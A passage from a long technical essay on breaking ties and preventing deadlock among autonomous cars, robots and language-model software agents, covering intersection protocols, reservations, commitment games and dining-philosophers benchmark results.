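In 32% of draws, no car moves, and the cars draw again a tenth of a second later. The chance that they are all still waiting after five draws is about 0.3%. In 26% of draws, two or more cars start together and must rely on their ordinary collision avoidance.

For n cars, the probability that exactly one moves is highest when each moves with probability 1/n, so the best setting for four cars is 0.25. With ten robots, a probability of 0.25 gives only a 19% chance per draw that exactly one moves, compared with 39% at 0.1. A designer who doesn't know how many vehicles will meet can't choose the best value in advance.

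Random draws suit rare standoffs between slow vehicles that can still stop if two of them start together. They are a poor way to run a busy junction, because any draw that doesn't select exactly one vehicle wastes time, and some draws lead two cars to start at once.

### Doorways and narrow corridors

Robots in buildings face the same problem without lanes or traffic lights, for example when two reach a doorway together at the same speed. Collision avoidance makes the problem worse if both robots respond in the same way.

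*LIVEPOINT* breaks the tie by changing speeds and leaving the paths alone. Before each move, the robots measure the angle between their relative position and their relative velocity. An angle near zero means that they are on symmetrical courses, and below 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) the program adjusts their speeds so that one is at least twice as fast as the other. The factor of two comes from a short calculation. If each robot has length l and is a distance d from the crossing point, the faster one has to travel d + l to get clear while the slower one travels d. Ignoring any small difference in their starting speeds, the ratio must therefore be at least

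1 + l/d.

If two robots are both ten robot lengths from the point where their paths cross, one needs to be only 10% faster to clear it before the other arrives, but at one length it needs to be twice as fast. Robots that notice the conflict early can therefore resolve it with a barely noticeable change in speed, but *LIVEPOINT* always allows for the worst case.

Chen and Chandra tested the method on two simulated drones, with 50 runs at a doorway and 50 at an intersection. All 100 runs succeeded. Without the speed adjustment, all 100 ended in collisions, and one established method deadlocked in every run at the intersection. Each method had the same result in all 50 runs of a scenario, so the repetitions may have added little to a single run. The proof that there is a unique best adjustment also applies only if the robots have different speeds, so it doesn't cover a perfect tie. In the simulation,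 robot 1 always updated its movements before robot 2, and robot 2 slowed down more, so the program's order of execution may have broken the tie.

Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can't pass by changing speed alone, so at least one must change its path. *Deconfliction of Motion Paths with Traffic Inspired Rules*, by Celi, Wang and colleagues, studies vehicles that each choose the safe command closest to their planner's command. When two of them meet head-on, the closest safe command may be to stop, and both do. In the paper's method, each vehicle detects when it has nearly stopped although its planner is still commanding it to move, then steers slightly to one side. A single number, the vehicle's bias, sets which side and how sharply it turns. If both steer to their own right, they pass. If one steers to its right and the other to its left, they head for the same side of the corridor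 and may block each other again, so the biases have to match.

In *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025) let robots learn how to pass each other. The robots learn by trial and error which winding number to aim for in each encounter. This number measures how far, and in which direction, one robot turns around the other. A conventional controller then plans movements that avoid collisions. In simulations and on real robots, the method outperformed the alternatives, particularly in dense and symmetrical scenes. These tests don't guarantee, as a proof could, how the robots would behave in scenes unlike those they trained on.

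Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, offer a proof for robots that have no IDs and exchange no messages. Each robot keeps to its path and stores a number z. It speeds up when z is positive, slows down when z is negative, and keeps its planned speed when z is zero. The robot watches its neighbours to estimate which robot will reach each contested stretch first, then raises z if it is ahead and lowers z if a neighbour is.

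In a perfect tie, z stays at zero for everyone and no order forms. The controller makes this state unstable when a conflict becomes urgent. Near zero, z follows (in simplified form)

τ · dz/dt = (aλ − ρ)z,

where τ sets the pace, ρ is the rate at which z fades, a is the robot's basic level of attention and λ measures how strongly changes in speed affect the estimates of who is ahead. While aλ is smaller than ρ, small differences between robots die out. As the robots get closer to a conflict, λ rises, and once aλ exceeds ρ the differences grow. A robot that is slightly ahead speeds up, which puts it further ahead and makes it speed up more, while its neighbour does the reverse. A pencil balanced on its point falls over for the same reason. Sensor noise or a slight difference in timing is enough to start it, so the robots need no random draw.

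Sinhmar and colleagues prove that the robots never collide, that they form an order without loops, and that every conflict clears in finite time, however many robots there are. The conditions are demanding. Every robot must run the controller and see far enough ahead, each conflict must be one that speed changes alone can resolve, and paths may not meet head-on. The geometry explains this last exclusion. If the robots must stay a distance d apart and their paths cross at an angle α, the contested stretch extends

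d / sin α

on either side of the crossing point. That is d at a right angle, 2d at 30 degrees and nearly 6d at 10 degrees, and it grows without limit as the paths line up. The corridor that Celi and colleagues study therefore still needs a steering rule. The proof also assumes a finite number of conflicts, so it doesn't rule out starvation for a robot facing a stream of cross-traffic that never ends.

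### When human drivers don't run the protocol

Most of these guarantees depend on every vehicle following the same rules, and human drivers don't. The proofs of Cai and colleagues no longer apply if even one person ignores a conflict request, and they also leave out pedestrians and cyclists. An engineer could reasonably conclude that such protocols are useless on public roads as long as any people still drive on them.

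Safety depends less than progress does on every vehicle taking part in the protocol. A car that always keeps its stopping distance doesn't need to know why the car ahead braked or whether a person was driving it. But the tests by Khayatian and colleagues cover only a car with priority that stops unexpectedly, not a driver who fails to yield, which is more worrying at a junction.

Pruekprasert and colleagues simulated that case, running 1,000 crossings from a standing start for each mix of drivers. When one of the four cars always claimed priority, as a pushy human driver might, there were no collisions, and the average crossing time fell from 5.7 seconds to 5.4. They suggest that the selfish car made the tie easier to break, because the others had to let it through and then had only three cars to put in order.

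Drivers who behaved at random were more dangerous. When one of them met three cars that claim priority at first but back down when necessary, 0.4% of crossings from a standing start ended in a collision, and 1.1% did when the cars were already moving. Collision rates on real roads would probably be higher, because the simulated cars could brake at 50 m/s². That would stop a car travelling at the simulation's speed limit of 16.7 m/s in under 3 metres. At the 8 m/s² that Khayatian and colleagues assume, the car would need more than 17 metres.

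Another response is to have the automated car adapt to the human driver. In parking lots, drivers often pass on whichever side is convenient, and Celi and colleagues want an automated car to go along with them even where the local rule says otherwise. They show that a car can calculate another vehicle's steering bias exactly from one near-standoff, if it knows that vehicle's destination and current control command. Automated vehicles could share that information, but with a human driver the car would have to guess both from sensor data, and a wrong guess would send the two vehicles to the same side.

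Adapting also has a drawback that a simulation of single crossings can't show. If automated cars always give way to anyone who pushes in, drivers may learn to push in, and an automated car at a busy junction could wait indefinitely while a long line of them goes first. Token counts don't help, because human drivers never check them.

For now, full ordering protocols work best where someone controls who enters, as in a warehouse or a container port. On public roads, a designer can have automated cars keep a stopping distance from everyone and use the shared queue only with cars that have identified themselves as running it. Traffic lights, which most drivers already obey, can set the order between people and machines.

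## Messages, reservations and binding commitments

Cai and colleagues' queue works only if every request and token count arrives, and radio doesn't guarantee that. Suppose car A asks car B to let it cross first. After sending the request, A still doesn't know what B will do, because B may not have received it or may have sent A the same request. A can safely go only when it knows that B will wait.

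### Why waiting has to be the default

The two-generals problem shows how hard such knowledge is to get. Two armies camp on opposite sides of a valley and will lose unless they attack together. Their generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes attacking at dawn but won't attack without a reply. The other replies but can't tell whether the reply arrived and so wants a confirmation, which would itself need confirming, and so on.

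No number of messages can guarantee that both generals attack together. Suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general attacks either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or one army might attack alone. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest.

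Two cars at a crossing have an easier task than agents that must act together, because they only have to avoid both going at once. If each car must wait until it has permission, B can send A permission and then wait, whether or not A receives it. A goes if the message arrives, and otherwise both cars wait, which is safe. If cars instead went unless they heard an objection, any lost objection could cause a collision.

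Waiting by default is safe but adds delay, most of which can be avoided by repeating the message. If the radio loses 30% of messages independently, the chance of losing all five copies of a message is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A lorry parked between the cars could block all five, so the real chance is probably higher. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, allow a designer to relax both kinds of requirement, replacing "never" with a bounded probability and "eventually" with a bounded time. When waiting is the default, lost messages make it harder to meet the time limit but don't make collisions more likely.

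### From a traffic light to a protocol that cars can run

A traffic light needs no messages between cars, but it makes them wait even when the crossing road is empty. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) shows how cars can use broadcasts to reduce this waiting without giving up the safe default. Its proofs hold for a junction of any shape and any number of cars.

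In their model, each incoming lane has a queue. A move pairs the lane by which a car enters with the lane by which it leaves. Two moves are compatible if two cars can make them in the same round. In each round, the car at the front of each queue decides whether to go, the queues advance, and the cars read their sensors and broadcast. A broadcast reaches the front car in every lane unless equipment fails. A protocol must let only front cars go, never send two cars on incompatible moves in the same round, and eventually let every front car go.

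The designer starts with a policy, a rule for someone who can see the whole junction. The policy lists the moves allowed in the next round, given everything that has happened so far. It must never allow two incompatible moves in the same round, and it must allow every move again and again over time. A traffic light that cycles through groups of compatible moves is one such policy. Another runs the same cycle but serves only the lanes with ambulances in them while an ambulance is waiting.

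No car can see the whole junction, so the next step is to convert the policy into a rule that each car can follow. A car goes if it knows that it is at the front and that the policy allows its move, and otherwise it waits. By definition, a car knows something if it is true in every situation that would leave the car with the same memory and sensor readings. A lost message leaves more situations possible, so the car knows less and waits more often. If all the cars share a clock, each policy produces exactly one pattern of behaviour. Every safe protocol also implements some policy that never allows a conflict, so a designer who searches among policies won't miss any safe protocol.

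So far this only reproduces the traffic light. Alpturer and colleagues then allow a car to go on red if it knows that doing so is safe. Cars with a green light have priority. The protocol then considers the other lanes in a rotating order, and a car may go if its move is compatible with those of all the higher-priority cars that are going. The protocol is safe, and it is live as long as the light eventually turns green for every move.

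### What "optimal" means at a junction

A car waits unnecessarily if it could have gone in that round without causing a conflict. One protocol dominates another if, for every pattern of arrivals and failures, every car crosses at least as early under the first as under the second. A protocol is optimal if no other protocol strictly dominates it.

This definition counts some wasteful protocols as optimal. Suppose a protocol makes a lone car wait at an empty junction for two rounds for no reason. Two more cars, A and B, then arrive, and only one of them can go at a time. The protocol sends A first if they have seen the lone car and B first if they haven't. If an improved protocol sent the lone car off at once, A and B wouldn't see it, so B would go first and A would cross later than before. The improved protocol therefore doesn't dominate the wasteful one, which still counts as optimal.

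Alpturer and colleagues therefore also use lexicographic optimality, which compares two protocols at the first round where they differ. The better one sends every car that the other sends and at least one more. When cars share all their information and nothing fails, a protocol is optimal in this sense exactly when no car waits unnecessarily. But an optimal protocol doesn't guarantee short queues, because sending one more car now counts as better even if it leads to more waiting later.

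If cars can't exchange messages, a protocol that is essentially a traffic light is lexicographically optimal, so improving on it requires messages between cars.

### Silent cars

Alpturer and colleagues consider two kinds of failure. In a crash failure, which here has nothing to do with a collision, a car's transmitter stops working for good. In a sending omission, some of a car's messages never go out. In their protocol for these conditions, each front car broadcasts only its lane and its intended exit. A car then goes through the lanes that come before its own in the rotating order and lists the moves that other cars might make:

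1. If it has heard from a lane, it adds the announced move, unless that move conflicts with one already on the list.
2. If it has heard nothing, it adds every move from that lane that is compatible with the list, because a car with a broken radio may be there.
3. It goes if its own move is compatible with everything on the list.

A car that receives no broadcast from a lane cannot tell whether the lane is empty or holds a car that isn't transmitting, so it may wait unnecessarily. The broadcasts therefore help most when the junction is crowded and every lane has a car to announce its move. A camera that could detect an empty approach would avoid much of this waiting, and the model allows for such sensors.

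Older cars without radios need almost no special treatment, because to the rest of the system they look like cars whose transmitters have failed. Their drivers obey the traffic light and don't need to know that the protocol exists. Cars with radios go on red only when they can avoid the older cars.

A weakness of the model is that it assumes, in both cases, that receivers never fail. A broadcast reaches all the front cars or none of them, so they all work from the same messages. Without this assumption, the procedure can cause a collision. Suppose the rotating order is west, south, north at a crossroads where cars drive on the right and may not make U-turns. The western car is turning right, the southern car left and the northern car right, so the southern and northern cars are heading for the same exit. The southern car hears that the western car is turning right, finds no conflict and goes.

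The northern car's receiver fails in that round, so the car assumes that the western car might make any move. Every move the southern car could make conflicts with at least one of those moves, so the northern car concludes that the southern car will wait. Its own right turn is compatible with anything the western car might do, so it goes as well and collides with the southern car at the exit.

Alpturer and colleagues believe their techniques also apply when receivers fail. That is plausible for the general method, because a car would still need to know its move is safe, but the resulting procedure would have to be more cautious than this one.

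### Reserving space and time

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone's *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008) describes a junction where a computer, the intersection manager, decides when each car may enter. An approaching car sends the manager its expected arrival time, speed, lane and size. The manager divides the junction into small tiles and simulates the car's path to find which tiles it will occupy and when. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same times, the manager confirms the reservation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car, which may not enter without a confirmation, slows down and sends another request.

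Reservations can let cars cross a junction closer together than rounds can. A five-metre car travelling at 10 metres per second occupies a tile 2.5 metres wide for 0.75 seconds, the time it takes to travel its own length plus the tile's width. A car on a crossing path could enter the same tile after that time plus a margin for error, instead of waiting for the whole junction to clear.

Lost messages cause no collisions here either, because a car stays out of the junction if its request or confirmation doesn't arrive. If the confirmation is lost, the manager wastes a little space by keeping tiles free for a car that isn't coming. A broken manager is more serious, because nobody can get a reservation and all traffic stops. Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider it an advantage for a protocol to need no central decision-maker, partly because the failure of one node then can't bring down the whole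 system. A junction with a manager therefore needs a simpler rule to fall back on, such as an all-way stop.

### Ending a permission safely

Cars can also negotiate without a manager. In *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*, ordinary traffic rules determine which cars a car must ask for permission. Each lane has a table with a row for every manoeuvre and a column for every other direction of approach. Each entry shows whether the car needs permission from traffic coming from that direction. A car that grants permission gives the requesting car priority and must stay out until that car has left.

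An earlier version of this protocol attached a timer to each permission. The timer prevented deadlock, since no permission could last forever, but it was safe only if the car finished its manoeuvre in time. If a car had to stop in the middle of the junction, its permission could run out while it was still there, and the protocol could then let another car drive into it.

The newer version replaces the timer with an explicit release message, which the car sends after leaving the junction. Because this message may also go missing, the waiting cars regularly check that car's position and release themselves once they calculate that it has left. In simulations of a left turn across a priority road, the protocol reduced dangerous situations and collisions. The tests covered only this manoeuvre and used no real vehicles.

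A timer is still useful for a car that has permission but hasn't yet entered the junction, provided the car stops before entering when time runs out. Once the car is inside, its permission should end only when there is evidence that it has left. The same caution applies to the other messages.

| If this message doesn't arrive | What happens under a safe protocol |
|---|---|
| Request | The asker waits and asks again |
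| Permission | The asker waits, and others hold back for no reason |
| Cancellation by the car with permission | The space stays empty |
| Release after crossing | Others wait until they can tell that the car has left |
| Withdrawal by the car that gave permission | The other car may still enter, so nobody may act on the withdrawal until that car acknowledges it |

The withdrawal is the only message that takes a right away from the car that receives it. Any other message can be lost safely, as long as the sender doesn't gain a right by sending it.

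### The advantage of committing first

All these protocols assume that the cars will cooperate. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation* notes that malicious drivers can exploit a system in which cars disclose their intentions by message. Cars that aren't malicious can also have an incentive to exploit it. In the crossing game, a car's payoff is 3 for going first, 1 for waiting for the other car and −10 for a crash. A gains if it can convince B that it will go whatever happens, because B's best response is then to wait. An irrevocable commitment, such as software that visibly never brakes for cross-traffic, therefore benefits A if only A makes one.

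The danger comes when both cars try. Suppose each commits at a random moment within a two-second window and a message takes a tenth of a second to arrive. If the two moments are less than a tenth of a second apart, neither car learns of the other's commitment in time. The chance of this is

1 − (1.9/2)², or about 9.8%,

and each car's average payoff is about 0.83. But each car gains by committing earlier than the other, so the window is likely to shrink. If both commit within half a second, the chance of a collision rises to 36% and the average payoff falls to −2.3. That is far worse than the 0.21 that each car could expect with no way of committing at all.

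A protocol can keep commitments useful by limiting their form, for example by allowing only conditional ones such as "I will go if you have agreed to wait". If two cars both make this commitment, neither condition holds, so both wait. They then need a tie-break, but they don't collide.

Another option is to make every claim revocable while the car can still stop, so that claims are of little use for intimidating others. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 metres to stop. The cars must therefore settle any conflict before either is that close to the point where their paths cross, with some distance to spare for message delays.

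The designer can also make agents commit in sequence. An intersection manager, for example, records claims one at a time and rejects any that conflicts with an earlier one. This prevents simultaneous commitments but still rewards whoever asks first, so a fleet may reserve slots long before it knows whether it will need them.

None of these rules can stop a car from refusing to slow down. They remove the reward for refusing only if other cars can report it and someone punishes it, or if a car physically cannot enter without permission.

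### Talk, deposits and penalties

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. It can still help at the crossing. Suppose that before the game, each car announces either "go" or "wait". If exactly one says "go", it goes and the other waits, and neither gains by doing anything else. If both say the same thing, they fall back on the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 3/14 to each. Let q be the probability that the other car says "go". A car will choose its announcement at random only if both are equally good:

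(3/14)q + 3(1 − q) = q + (3/14)(1 − q), so q = 0.78.

Each car's expected payoff rises from 0.21 to 0.83, and the chance of a collision falls from 4.6% to 3.0%. Each further round of talk helps less. In an equilibrium where both cars use the same odds, the payoff approaches 1 but never exceeds it, because each car keeps insisting on going first. A coin flip by a roadside device gives each car an expected payoff of 2.

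A message is unreliable when its sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. If saying "I am in a hurry" gets a car priority, every car has a reason to say it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict and a tolerant mechanism for negotiations in which agents first declare how much their goals are worth to them. The strict mechanism gives agents less reason to manipulate it, but the tolerant one is more efficient.

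A deposit gives an agent a reason to keep its reservation. Suppose a fleet reserves a spare slot for each car in case it arrives early, and this flexibility is worth 20 cents per trip. If the manager keeps a 50-cent deposit for every unused slot, the fleet loses money by booking spares. Honest cars also lose deposits when traffic makes them miss their slots. If they miss 5%, the average cost is 2.5 cents per crossing. The manager can reduce this cost by refunding the deposit when a car cancels early enough for another to use the slot. The manager should acknowledge each cancellation, or a car could lose its deposit because of a radio fault.

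The right penalty for breaking a promise depends on the promise. If giving up a slot costs other cars 30 cents in delay, a 30-cent penalty is about right, because a car will then withdraw only when it gains more than the others lose. A larger penalty would prevent some useful withdrawals. But a promise to stay out while another car crosses protects people's lives, so breaking it should not become worthwhile at any price.

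### Programs that read each other

Software can show others the code that will make its decisions, which lets it make a kind of promise that people can't. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyses games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A program might cooperate if the other's text is identical to its own and punish the other player if it isn't. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching to a different one. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can sustain outcomes in a game played once that would otherwise require repeated play, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself.

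This can be useful at a junction and harmful in a market. The two pricing programs from the earlier example can't keep their price at $10 in a market that opens only once, because undercutting is more profitable. But suppose each seller submits this rule: "If your text is the same as mine, charge $10, and otherwise charge $6." A seller that submits an undercutting program instead now faces a rival charging $6, the competitive price, and loses the extra profit. Charging $10 becomes an equilibrium even though the market opens only once. Letting rivals read each other's bidding software could therefore raise prices, although showing it only to the market operator would not carry this risk.

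Comparing text is also fragile, since one extra space would make two equivalent programs fail the comparison. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this by having a program usually simulate its opponent and copy what the simulation does. With a small probability, the program cooperates without running a simulation, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Both approaches need some proof that an agent actually runs the program it shows.

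### Contracts between learning agents

A contract can change what agents gain from their actions without requiring them to reveal their code. Suppose two taxi fleets share a junction. A fleet that enters before the exit is clear saves one minute but delays the other by three. If both do this, each ends up two minutes worse off than if neither did. The fleets could sign a contract under which a fleet that enters early pays the other the equivalent of two minutes. Entering early would then bring a net loss of one minute, so neither fleet would do it. Both have a reason to sign, because each avoids the two-minute loss.

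In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell test this idea on agents that learn by trial and error. Before acting, one agent proposes a contract that transfers rewards under stated conditions, and the others accept or reject it. If agents can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium in which they act rationally at each stage maximises their total reward. Contracts helped self-interested agents reach higher total rewards in experiments that included simple one-move games and simulations of shared resources and pollution.

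These results depend on an enforcer that can observe whether a condition holds and always carries out the transfer. On a road, someone would have to establish which car blocked the junction, and a fleet could dispute the finding. The agents also maximise only their own combined payoff and ignore everyone who didn't sign. For example, the two sellers could agree that whoever charges less than $10 pays the other $300. Undercutting gains a seller less than $200, so this contract would keep the price high. A platform that enforces contracts between agents therefore has to decide which ones to refuse.

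### What cars could tell each other in 2026

The messages in established standards for connected cars do much less than any of these protocols require. The American Basic Safety Message and the European Cooperative Awareness Message report a car's position, speed and heading up to ten times a second. They help other cars predict what it will do, but contain no requests or commitments. SAE International's 2023 standard for sharing and coordinating manoeuvres, J3186, lets vehicles propose a manoeuvre and agree on it, but a message format cannot make the agreement binding.

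Few cars could use such messages. The American road safety regulator proposed in 2017 to require new cars to have radios for communicating with one another, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. In November 2024, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for a system based on mobile-phone technology and set a deadline for phasing out the older Wi-Fi-based system. In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted Wi-Fi-based radios in several models, beginning with the eighth-generation Golf. The two systems can't communicate directly with each other.

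In 2020, Mariani and colleagues observed that commercial cars able to merge or change lanes automatically did so without coordinating directly with other vehicles. A designer of protocols for public roads in 2026 should still expect that most cars won't communicate with other vehicles, and should use reservations and negotiated permissions mainly within a single fleet or on a closed site.

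## Preventing deadlock among software agents that share resources

A company's own computer system is a closed site too, because software agents can reach its files and tools only through a platform. Unlike a road authority, the platform can give each agent its own copy of a file and undo a change.

Suppose several language-model agents maintain an online shop's software. They share a codebase, a budget for model calls, and a search tool that accepts ten calls a minute. Agent A locks the login file, then finds it also needs the payments file. Agent B has locked the payments file and needs the login file, so both wait forever.

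The search tool is more likely to cause starvation. If twenty agents all retry at the start of each minute and ten get through, the same ten could succeed every time unless a queue sets the order.

A budget is different because agents can't return money they have spent. Suppose two tasks cost $6 each and the budget is $10. If both agents start and each spends $5, the money is gone and neither has finished. If each had to reserve the full $6 before starting, only one could start, and it would finish. Without such a rule, agents might not hold back. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource.

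### Five philosophers and five forks

The standard deadlock puzzle began as a 1965 exam question by Edsger Dijkstra about computers competing for tape drives. In the famous version, five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down afterwards. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, all four of Coffman's conditions hold, and each philosopher waits forever for the neighbour on the right to put down a fork.

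Programmers have five standard remedies, each with its own cost.

One way to prevent deadlock is to have every agent acquire resources in the same fixed order. In the dining philosophers problem, the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered one first. The philosopher holding the highest-numbered fork in use can always eat, because any fork that philosopher still needs has a higher number and must be free. This order is harder for software agents to follow because they often discover what they need as they work. An agent that has locked file 7 and then finds that it needs file 3 must release 7, lock 3 and then 7, and reread both in case another agent has changed them.

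Under all-or-nothing acquisition, a philosopher picks up both forks in one step or takes neither. No loop of waiting philosophers can form, because nobody holds one fork while waiting for another. But a philosopher can starve if the two neighbours' meals keep overlapping, since at least one of the two forks is then always in use. Software agents must also list the files they might need in advance, so they tend to lock some they never use.

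Expiring locks protect the other agents from one that crashes or never releases a file. If each lock lasts ten minutes unless its holder renews it, the others wait at most ten minutes for a crashed agent. A slow agent is more dangerous, because it may write to the file after another agent has taken over, like a car whose permission runs out while it is still in the junction. With files, the platform can prevent this by numbering the locks and rejecting any write that carries an out-of-date number. The expiry times should also vary, because if all five philosophers put down their forks together and then reach left again together, they are in livelock.

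With forced release, the platform lets deadlocks happen and then breaks them. It looks for a loop in the wait-for graph, picks one agent in the loop, undoes that agent's unfinished changes and frees its files. This may waste hours of paid model time, and the platform can't undo an email the agent has sent or a payment it has made. To avoid undoing the same agent's work repeatedly, the platform can always pick the agent in the loop that started most recently and let it keep its original start time when it retries.

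A central scheduler must approve each request before an agent can take a resource. In the dining philosophers problem, it only has to limit the table to four of the five philosophers at a time. If four philosophers each hold one fork, the fifth fork is next to at least one of them, who can pick it up and eat. But like an intersection manager, a scheduler stops every agent if it fails and delays them all if it is slow.

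### Language models at the table

Ordinary programs follow such rules exactly, but language-model agents decide what to do from a written prompt. A designer therefore needs to know whether these agents obey a rule and whether they can coordinate without one. The benchmark *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests both with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta.

Five copies of a model play the dining philosophers. In each step, an agent sees the state of its own two forks, then takes the left one, takes the right one, releases what it holds or waits. If two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. An agent with both forks automatically eats and puts them down. Each run lasts up to 30 steps. The agents either all choose at once or take turns, seeing the results of earlier moves. A run counts as a deadlock if, at the end of any step, every fork is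 held but no agent has two. According to the paper, a run also counts as a deadlock if any agent has not reached its target number of meals by step 30.

The table gives the results without messages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Agent | Runs in each mode | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34–74) | 60.0% (39–78) |
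| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48–86) | 25.0% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

When all agents acted at once, random moves led to the fewest deadlocks, and only GPT-5.2's interval overlaps with the one for random moves. Like cars from one fleet, five copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which here causes the deadlock. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simple games, where similar reasoning helps two copies of a model when they must choose the same action and hurts them when they must choose different ones. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this problem the symmetry trap.

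### What broke the symmetry

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. All the agents still acted at once.

| Change | Runs | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% (74–97) | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% (70–95) | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% (1–24) | 0.53 |
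| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% (64–95) | 0.15 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5.0% (1–24) | 0.59 |
| Prompt to vary the timing of grabs | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.28 |
| Prompt with an order for taking forks | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.73 |
| Prompt that leaves out the goal | 20 | 100% (84–100) | 0 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10.0% (3–26) | 1.11 |

A single round of messages probably fails because all the agents send at once. Agents that reason alike announce the same plan and have to act before they can revise it. Further rounds let them settle on different plans, although with three rounds they followed their announced plans only 76% of the time. The extra rounds required four to five times as many model calls, while an extra paragraph in the prompt added almost no overhead.

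Under the ordering prompt, even-numbered agents were to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. With five agents, this change produced the most meals of any, but also the most uneven distribution of them. If all five follow the rule exactly and always want to eat, two starve, because each competes for its first fork with a lower-numbered neighbour that wins every tie. A designer who adopts an ordering rule should therefore add a fair way of settling ties, such as favouring the agent that has waited longest.

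Doubling the group helped because a circular wait around the table now requires ten agents to hold one fork each at the same time. Larger teams are not necessarily safer, though, because two agents that each hold a file the other needs are deadlocked regardless of the size of the team.

### How much weight the results can bear

The samples are small. No deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true deadlock rate as high as 16%, or higher if the runs weren't independent. With the ordering prompt, all 20 runs produced the same number of meals, so they may provide little more evidence than a single run. The message and prompt tests with encouraging results also used only one model. The single round of messages was also tried on Llama 4 Maverick, and didn't help there either.

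The counting rules cause further problems. When all agents acted at once, a run counted as a deadlock after one bad step, even though an agent could have put its fork down in the next step. When agents acted in turn, most of Claude Opus 4.5's failures were timeouts. The model spent about 36% of its moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its agents each held on to one fork and made useless grabs until step 30.

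The paper seems to count timeouts inconsistently. No model averaged as many as four meals per run when acting in turn, so many runs must have ended with at least one of the five agents unfed. Under the stated rule, those runs are deadlocks, yet the paper reports no deadlocks for three of the models. Claude averaged about 2.3 meals per run and Gemini 1.7, although Claude's deadlock rate was 60% and Gemini's was zero, so the deadlock rates for acting in turn are a poor guide to which model makes more progress.

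Developers have since replaced all five models. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested some newer models, with 30 five-agent runs for each. Deadlock occurred in 10% of runs for both Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.4. This was not a direct replication, because the agents took turns in a shuffled order, had only five turns each and needed a separate turn to eat. The study also didn't repeat the tests of messages and prompts.

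The later study shows why a designer should count meals as well as deadlocks. The smaller model Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of runs but produced no meals. By deadlock rate alone, it would look better than GPT-5.4, which produced some.

Newer models don't always coordinate better. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that couldn't agree on a code in advance. In the game they played, the safe move was to remove a wall, revealing what was behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol made this move far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to make it more often, but led some smaller models to assume a shared code that didn't exist.

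### Locks in large coding projects

Developers have encountered similar failures outside the laboratory. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) describes how the software company Cursor set many agents to work on one project. The agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some held the lock too long or never released it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin's fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting didn't help.

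In *DPBench*, one paragraph in the prompt was enough, but the benchmark's software enforced who held each fork and took the forks back after every meal, so the agents only had to choose which fork to take first. Cursor's agents had to remember to release the lock themselves in the middle of long tasks. Expiring locks and a platform that rejects writes made without the lock would probably have prevented most of these errors, but the agents would still have had to queue because they all needed the same lock.

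Having agents lock separate tasks works better when there are enough tasks for all of them. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder. If two claimed the same task, git forced the second to pick another. This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing.

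When the agents then tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single large task, they all hit the same bug, and each fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini split the task by compiling a random selection of most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and only the rest with the new one, so that different agents found different bugs. Better locks would only have made 15 agents wait while one fixed the shared bug.

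### Copies and late checks

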